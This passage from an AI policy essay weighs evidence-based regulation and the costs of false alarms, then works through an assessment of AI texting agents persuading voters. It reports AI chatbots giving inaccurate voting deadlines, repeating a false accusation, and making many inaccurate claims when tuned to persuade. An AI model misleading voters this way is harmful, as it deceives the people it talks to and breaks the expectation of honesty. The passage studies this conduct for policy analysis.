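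Casper and colleagues also compare some calls for more evidence with the tobacco and fossil fuel industries' tactic of emphasising doubt to delay action. They complain that five of the 2024 article's seventeen authors had undisclosed ties to companies, although a general note about unlisted affiliations was later added to the article. A financial interest is a good reason to check an argument carefully, but it doesn't show that the argument is wrong.

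Casper and colleagues' most useful contribution is the distinction between substantive and process regulation. *Substantive* regulation limits what developers may do with their systems, like a ban on a food ingredient. *Process* regulation governs how they do it, like a requirement for nutrition labels. Casper and colleagues accept that limited scientific understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, but they see it as a reason to adopt process rules, because registration, outside risk assessments and incident reports produce the missing evidence. If a government requires registration for models above a certain cost and sets that threshold badly, some companies do unnecessary paperwork.

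They list fifteen such measures. By their count, the European Union had nine fully in place in February 2025, and the United States had one, a government AI institute. Legal duties matter here because lawyers commonly advise companies not to write dangers down, in case the documents are used in court.

Process regulation resembles monitoring in the county example, since it costs little and makes the next decision better informed. But the county still loses 500 if a theft happens while it is monitoring, and a government that only collects reports may likewise document a disaster in detail without preventing it. The two kinds of rule also overlap in practice. For example, requiring a three-month outside assessment before release delays the release by three months.

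The two sides disagree less than the argument suggests. Bommasani and others argue in *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (*Science*, 2025) that evidence should inform policy and that policy should also speed up the production of evidence. The second claim is much the same as the case for process rules. The two sides still disagree about how strong the evidence must be before a government restricts a model, and who has to provide it.

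Narayanan and Kapoor reject policy based on estimates of extinction risk. In the Knight Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, they propose policies that remain helpful, or at least harmless, if the assumptions behind them prove wrong. They prefer *resilience*, which means acting before harm occurs so that society can limit the damage when it does. Examples are early warning systems, protection for whistleblowers, more technical expertise in government and help for software developers who use AI to find flaws before attackers do. They call most of these measures "no regret" policies because people with very different views of AI could support them.

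Narayanan and Kapoor are more tentative about other policies, such as promoting open-weight models and competition. These would help if AI develops like earlier technologies, but could make a superintelligent system harder to control. They recommend pursuing such policies cautiously and being ready to change course.

Resilience works well against harms from which people can recover, such as fraud or a week-long cloud outage, but much less well against an event that leaves few survivors. Narayanan and Kapoor regard catastrophic misalignment as the most speculative of the risks they discuss and expect human control, testing and several layers of defence to contain it. Someone who doubts those defences will want restrictions as well. The policy disagreement is therefore largely about whether the first serious failure would leave time to respond.

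### Positions and measures in 2026

In 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor returned to the subject in a Knight Institute essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* They were answering a writer who thinks AI's emergent capabilities could quickly make it dangerous in many new fields, and that this justifies restricting what companies may release. According to a summary by Downes, who disagrees with the essay, they object that such interventions restrict people because of anticipated harms, limit the liberty of people not directly responsible for the harm, and bypass normal government processes. The first objection applies to any precaution against a threat that has not yet harmed anyone, so it can't be decisive alone. The other two are better reasons to design a rule carefully.

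*Radical Optionality* argues for keeping options open. It assumes that transformative AI is a real possibility within ten years, that it is profoundly uncertain what such systems could do and how society should respond, and that some government oversight is inevitable. A government that accepts this can build the capacity to oversee AI before deciding how strict to be. But having that capacity may tempt officials to use it, and a critic of government power would object for that reason.

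Company leaders also moved towards restraint. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. The news agency ANI reported that Anthropic committed to the first step and that OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to match it. A company can bring in outside evaluators on its own, but if it slows down alone, it may fall behind.

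On 29 September, six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the Associated Press described as a voluntary agreement to "self-police". It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Most of these measures would produce evidence, but Casper and colleagues warn that voluntary transparency can mislead, since companies may reveal only what reflects well on them.

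Legal reporting duties also have gaps. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* examines whether European law would have required a report of the July break-in at Hugging Face. It finds important limits in the reporting duty and urges regulators to interpret the law according to its purpose, so that similar incidents are reported. Its other examples are a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a software distribution service, and a June breach of an Australian government health portal.

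### The costs of a false alarm

A precaution can be sensible even if it usually turns out to be unnecessary. At a likelihood of 2.7%, full precaution is just worth its cost to the county. If 37 similar counties each hired a clerk at that likelihood, about 36 would see no attempted theft that year and could conclude that they had wasted their money. Officials should give the likelihood and their reasoning when they announce the precaution, because the same explanation will sound like an excuse if they first give it afterwards.

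The direct cost is usually the easiest to count. Lost benefits are harder to count because nobody can identify the patient a delayed model would have helped, or the supplier who would have charged less if the county had paid on time. Leaving out these benefits makes precaution look better than it is. In the county's case, including them raised the cost from 10 to 150 and changed the best choice.

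Restrictions can also concentrate power. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that licences and bans on open-weight models would leave a few companies in control of AI and create single points of failure. If the state allowed only one approved payment agent, a trick that worked on it in one county would work in every county. A supporter of licensing can answer that inspectors can watch three companies more easily than three thousand. Which effect matters more depends on whether the main danger is a criminal with a copied model or a flaw in a model that everybody uses.

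Each false alarm can weaken the next warning. Suppose that 5% of the staff who still follow warnings stop doing so each time one comes to nothing. After ten false alarms, the share who still follow them is

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

If precaution therefore prevents only 60% of the loss it used to, its saving compared with waiting falls from 800 to 480, and its break-even probability rises from 1.25% to about 2.1%. The damage also spreads to people who were not involved in the earlier warnings. A warning is easier to withdraw without embarrassment if it specifies the model, the period and the sign that would end the alarm.

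Publishing a warning may also teach attackers. Suppose that a detailed report about the payment agent helps counties halve their loss from each theft, from 1,000 to 500, but triples the chance of a theft from 1% to 3%. The expected loss rises from 10 to 15, so publishing the report does harm. It would reduce the expected loss only if the chance of a theft less than doubled. Software researchers commonly limit this risk by telling the supplier first and publishing the details after a fix is available. The county can likewise warn its neighbours to confirm new bank accounts by telephone, and give the exact wording that fooled the agent only to the company that can repair it.

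## A worked example: AI agents persuading voters

Some American political campaigns now use AI agents to text voters, answer their questions and argue back. If the agents changed enough minds, they could decide an election. Researchers have shown that AI can change people's opinions in conversation, but they have very little evidence about its effect on real votes.

### Stating the threat

"AI could manipulate an election" is too vague to test. Working forward from what AI can do and backward from a changed election result reveals several separate threats. A campaign can send agents to voters, voters can ask a chatbot their own questions, and someone can fake a politician's voice. The last happened in the 2024 election cycle, when New Hampshire residents received calls in which an AI imitation of President Biden's voice told them to skip the state's Democratic primary (Wisconsin Public Radio,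 *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election*, 2026).

An analyst could define the threat from texting agents as follows. In the three months before a statewide American election, a campaign or outside group uses AI agents to hold text conversations with voters, and these conversations change enough votes to elect a candidate who would have lost without the agents.

The definition covers honest persuasion as well as lies. Many people would see no harm in an agent that won votes with accurate information, so the analyst has to judge severity separately.

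### What the experiments found

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with skilled human persuaders in four experiments involving 6,923 people. In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI system without being told which, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI system about a non-political topic.

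| Persuader | Average shift compared with the control group (points) |
|---|---|
| Members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI held to human speed and message length | About 10 |
| AI | About 13 |

AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it can provide. At full speed it made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with about 12 when the researchers slowed it down. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did.

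The fourth experiment measured behaviour by letting participants give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence, compared with about 7 pence for professional canvassers. A donation is better evidence than a rating, but giving away part of a small bonus is probably easier than abandoning a preferred candidate. The researchers also cite earlier work in which AI's effects on attitudes and on behaviour were uncorrelated.

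They paid participants about £12 an hour, and the typical policy conversation lasted 14 minutes. Participants in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) were also paid, and they could collect the fee after two exchanges. They stayed for seven exchanges on average, so the conversations held their interest, but people who sign up for paid surveys may be unusually willing to chat.

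The effects fade. In the 2025 study, 36% to 42% of the immediate effect remained after a month. When the 2026 team contacted participants again five to ten months later, AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. Its effect on donations was no longer detectable after about four and a half months. A campaign would therefore do best to start conversations shortly before people vote.

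These experiments concerned policies and a charity, while Lin and colleagues (*Nature*, 2025) studied candidates. According to AEI's *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion*, about six minutes with a chatbot that favoured Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, roughly four times the effect of a typical political advertisement. The effects were larger in Canada and Poland. The participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, and Nature Asia (2025) cautions that the effects might not carry over to real political settings.

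Other researchers have found chatbots only about as persuasive as campaign advertising. For *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) showed some participants a real campaign video and had others talk to a chatbot. In the first of their two experiments, each method raised support for an immigration policy by about 13 percentage points at first and about 5 points five weeks later. But they had instructed their chatbots to build rapport and listen, as canvassers do. In the 2025 British study, a similar approach worked worse than telling the model to be persuasive, so Chen and colleagues may have underestimated how persuasive chatbots can be.

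It is also unclear how much the conversation itself matters. The British study found that a conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message. *Artificial intelligence reveals flaws in major theories of political persuasion* (Petrova, 2026) describes another study in which long conversations worked no better than a single basic argument. If that result holds more widely, a campaign could get the same effect from an ordinary leaflet.

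This threat has reached the step on the ladder of evidence where separate components have been shown to work. AI can change the opinions of people who agree to talk to it, and campaigns can deliver agents to real voters' phones. These studies did not test the whole process, from a text message to a changed vote.

### Testing the bare possibility

AI agents can use the same persuasive ability to correct a voter's mistakes or add to them. Hackenburg and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Costello, Pennycook and Rand in which conversations with AI durably reduced belief in conspiracy theories, and a 2026 study in which AI persuaded people to adopt such beliefs. The crudest argument for a government ban, that AI agents could mislead voters, therefore fails the test of alternative effects.

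A narrower argument still holds, because a campaign decides what its agents argue and wants votes more than it wants voters to have accurate beliefs. In the 2025 British study, about 30% of the AI's claims were inaccurate under the most persuasive combinations of settings, compared with 16% on average. Listeners' own suspicion provides little protection, since people in the 2026 experiments whose partner made more false claims were hardly more likely to feel that the partner had made things up.

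The test of alternative causes narrows the argument further, because human campaigners and advertisements can also swing a close election. Ordinary campaign texts also raise turnout slightly, according to Northeastern University's *Political texts can boost voter turnout, but only slightly, study finds* (2026). A ban on agents would leave all of these in place, so the analyst needs to know how much risk the agents add.

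Chen and colleagues estimated a chatbot would cost $48 to $74 for each vote gained, compared with $100 for advertising. But they assumed the chatbot would work as well in real life as in their experiments, while a video would have only 1% of its experimental effect. The 1% figure was the lowest answer from the 12 experts they surveyed. The median was 14%, which would reduce advertising's cost per vote gained to about $7. The agents may therefore add little for a campaign that can afford advertising. They could add more for one that relies on volunteers, who have to type each reply themselves.

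### Who could do it, and who would listen

Campaigns have an obvious motive to use AI agents, and they need little skill because companies sell the service. NPR's *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI* reports that one of these companies, Convos, worked on 10 campaigns in 2025 and about 50 in the first half of 2026. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes a congressional candidate in West Virginia whose team used chatbots to text voters even though he called himself "personally pretty against AI".

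A group that no company would serve could build its own agent. In the 2025 British study, extra training made a small, freely downloadable model about as persuasive as a leading model from 2024. Disclosure rules are a weak defence against persuasion. California and North Dakota require campaigns to tell people in the first message that they are talking to a machine, but Chen and colleagues found their chatbot equally persuasive whether it identified itself as human or AI. Disclosure might still discourage people from replying.

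The main obstacle is finding people willing to talk. Before Wisconsin's Supreme Court election in April 2026, a group supporting the liberal candidate, Chris Taylor, used an AI assistant to text more than 1.1 million people. Just over 10,000 replied, or about 0.9%. Chen and colleagues advertised a chatbot on Meta's platforms and offered people a dollar to use it. Of the 8,253 people who saw the advertisement, 73 wrote at least two messages, also about 0.9%. A partner at another texting company, Vector Political, who has a commercial interest in the results, told NPR that 5% to 10% of people respond and that 10% to 20% of those go on to exchange ten or more texts. That would be 0.5% to 2% of everyone who received a text.

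With these figures, an analyst can estimate the number of votes changed:

votes changed = people reached × share engaged × persuasion effect

| | Low case | High case | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| People reached | 1,000,000 | 3,000,000 | Low: slightly fewer than in Wisconsin. High: most voters in a fairly large state |
| Share who have a real conversation | 0.1% | 2% | Low: Wisconsin's reply rate, with a tenth of those people continuing. High: the top of Vector Political's range |
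| Votes gained per 100 conversations | 0.5 | 10 | Low: 14% of the 3.9-point effect on Trump voters. High: over twice that effect, to allow for better models and for texts sent in the last few days |
| Votes changed | 5 | 6,000 | |

Both cases assume that a one-point shift on the preference scale equals one vote per hundred people, which is a guess. The low case also uses the 14% figure from experts who were asked about video advertisements, not conversations.

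A voter who switches from one candidate to the other changes the margin by two, so 6,000 switches could overturn a lead of almost 12,000 votes. If four million people voted, that would be a lead of 0.3 percentage points. Results that close are rare, but George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes in 2000. The high case would have been more than enough to reverse that result, while the low case would not have changed it.

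These numbers are small because few people engage. If all three million people in the high case had a real conversation, the agents would change 300,000 votes. Getting more people to talk would help a campaign much more than a more persuasive model would, since engagement could rise fiftyfold, while persuasion could rise at most tenfold, from 10 votes per hundred conversations to 100.

The estimate also assumes that the opponent does nothing. In a close race, both sides would probably use agents, and their effects would partly cancel out. But adoption is uneven. Experts told NPR that Republicans were adapting to AI faster than Democrats.

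### What the elections of 2024 and 2026 show

The 2024 elections are weak evidence about this threat because few campaigns had the tools at the time. AI companies found little sign of people sharing the output of influence operations, but those operations mostly involved published content, not private conversations. Convos did not launch until 2025, and CBS News described AI texting as a new kind of canvassing that campaigns were trying out in the 2026 midterms. The relevant track record therefore starts in about 2025.

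Voters in the Wisconsin election talked with the assistant, but there is no measurement of its effect on them. The group behind it reported how many people replied but did not report how they voted. Taylor won by too wide a margin for 10,000 conversations to have decided the result.

Most of the evidence from the midterms of November 2026 concerns the quality of chatbots' answers. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) reports a test in which 13.9% of answers about how to vote were outdated or inaccurate, and 5.9% contained errors that could mislead a voter, for example about a deadline. AFP's *Spewing US election falsehoods, AI chatbots face scrutiny* describes three AI tools that repeated a false accusation against a Texas Senate candidate. The accusation bore the marks of a Russian disinformation campaign. Neither test measured how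 many voters believed the answers or acted on them, and both concern chatbots that voters consult rather than agents that campaigns deploy.

Even a careful study could easily miss an effect large enough to matter. In the high case, 2% of the people texted have a conversation and 10% of those change their vote, so each text raises a person's chance of supporting the candidate by

0.02 × 0.10 = 0.002

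or 0.2 percentage points. Suppose a pollster surveys 1,000 people who received the texts and 1,000 who didn't. The margin of error on the difference between the groups would be about 4.4 points, more than twenty times the effect. To detect it reliably, the pollster would need about a million people in each group. The survey would almost certainly report "no detected effect" whether the agents had changed no votes or 6,000.

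Votes are secret, so researchers can't look up how each person voted, but they can use published precinct results. A campaign could choose precincts at random, send its agents only to voters there, and compare the vote counts with those in the other precincts. This would test every step from contact to vote, including whether people are willing to reply.

### The completed assessment

| Item | Judgement in late November 2026 |
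|---|---|
| Threat | AI agents text voters before a statewide American election and change enough votes to reverse the result |
| Feasibility | Separate components work: AI persuades paid participants, and campaigns can text millions of voters. The whole route is untested in the studies reviewed |
| Level of concern | Moderate for races within about 0.3 points, low for others |
| Main unknowns | How many unpaid voters will hold long conversations, how often a changed opinion becomes a changed vote, and how far rival agents cancel out |
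| Votes changed in one state | Between 5 and 6,000, on the assumptions above |
| Likelihood of a reversed result | No estimate |
| Response | Require disclosure and reporting now, fund a field experiment, and agree in advance what result would justify limits |

The analyst should not give a likelihood, because her high estimate of votes changed is already 1,200 times her low one. She could use past elections to count how often races are close enough for AI agents to change the result, but she would also need to know how often one side has a large advantage in AI conversations, and campaigns have only just begun to use them. A single percentage would hide these gaps. The range of votes is still useful because it shows that the threat is confined to very close races unless many more people start replying to the agents.

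A ban would be hard to justify on this evidence. It would take away a cheap way for small campaigns to answer voters' questions, and would leave advertising untouched. Requiring reports would be much less of a burden. Campaigns could tell election officials how many people their agents texted, how many replied and how many had long conversations, and could keep the transcripts for auditors, with safeguards for voters' privacy. The records would also help officials find agents that give out wrong voting deadlines, so reporting would be worthwhile even if no agent ever changed an election result. That matters because nobody can calculate a break-even probability without first agreeing how much harm a reversed election would do.

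Three indicators would change the assessment:

| Indicator | Raises concern | Lowers concern |
|---|---|---|
| Share of texted voters who exchange ten or more messages, from audited records | Above 5% in a statewide race | Below 0.5% in each of ten campaigns |
| Vote counts in randomly chosen precincts | A gain of at least 0.2 points among the people texted | No gain, in trials large enough to detect 0.2 points |
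| Balance between the two sides in close races | One side has ten times as many conversations | Both sides have similar numbers |

If the precinct experiment finds a gain of 0.2 points, for example, legislators could limit how many voters one sponsor's agents may text in the final week. Officials should repeat the experiment when much better models appear.

### Adapting the steps to another threat

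The main obstacle would disappear if the threat were a chatbot that voters consult, because they would start the conversation themselves. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), an audit by Princeton's technology policy centre (CITP), cites surveys suggesting that between 8% and 40% of American adults have used AI for election information, depending on how the question is asked. Even the lower figure is about 20 million people. If a chatbot moved one in a thousand of them towards the same party, it would change 20,000 votes, though spread across the country.

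The analyst would then need to find out whether the answers lean in one direction. Princeton CITP had 160 people put the same questions to ChatGPT through their own accounts, and found that personalised answers leaned slightly towards each user's own party. Such a slant could make people more partisan, but much of its effect on the election result would cancel out. ChatGPT made an outright recommendation in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice. Princeton CITP's *After the election, ChatGPT will (sometimes) tell you who you should have* (2026) reports that this rose to 34 of 616 after the election, with most of the recommendations for Democrats.

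Chatbots may give more direct advice in longer conversations. In a Yale study described in Asharq Al-Awsat's *دراسة أميركية*, ChatGPT recommended a candidate in 79% of conversations once users had shared their political views. The researchers did not measure whether the recommendations were biased, which is what the analyst would most need to know.

The actors would also change, with the company that trains the chatbot mattering more than any campaign. Outsiders could still influence the answers. Marketplace's *Candidates campaign for AI attention* (2026) describes a candidate near Denver who found that chatbots did not recognise the office he was seeking, so he got himself and his opponents listed on the election website Ballotpedia. A propagandist could plant false material online in much the same way. The response would shift from campaign reporting to outside audits of the chatbots, which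 researchers can run without waiting for an election.

For an engineered virus, the analyst would have to change more of the steps. Testers could not try the whole attack, so they would rely on harmless substitutes and a safety margin. The analyst would look for obstacles in obtaining materials and laboratory skill, rather than in finding willing listeners. Because an epidemic can't be reversed the way an election result can be at the next election, officials would have a stronger reason to act on the worst case, and they could not wait for a field experiment to establish whether it was real.
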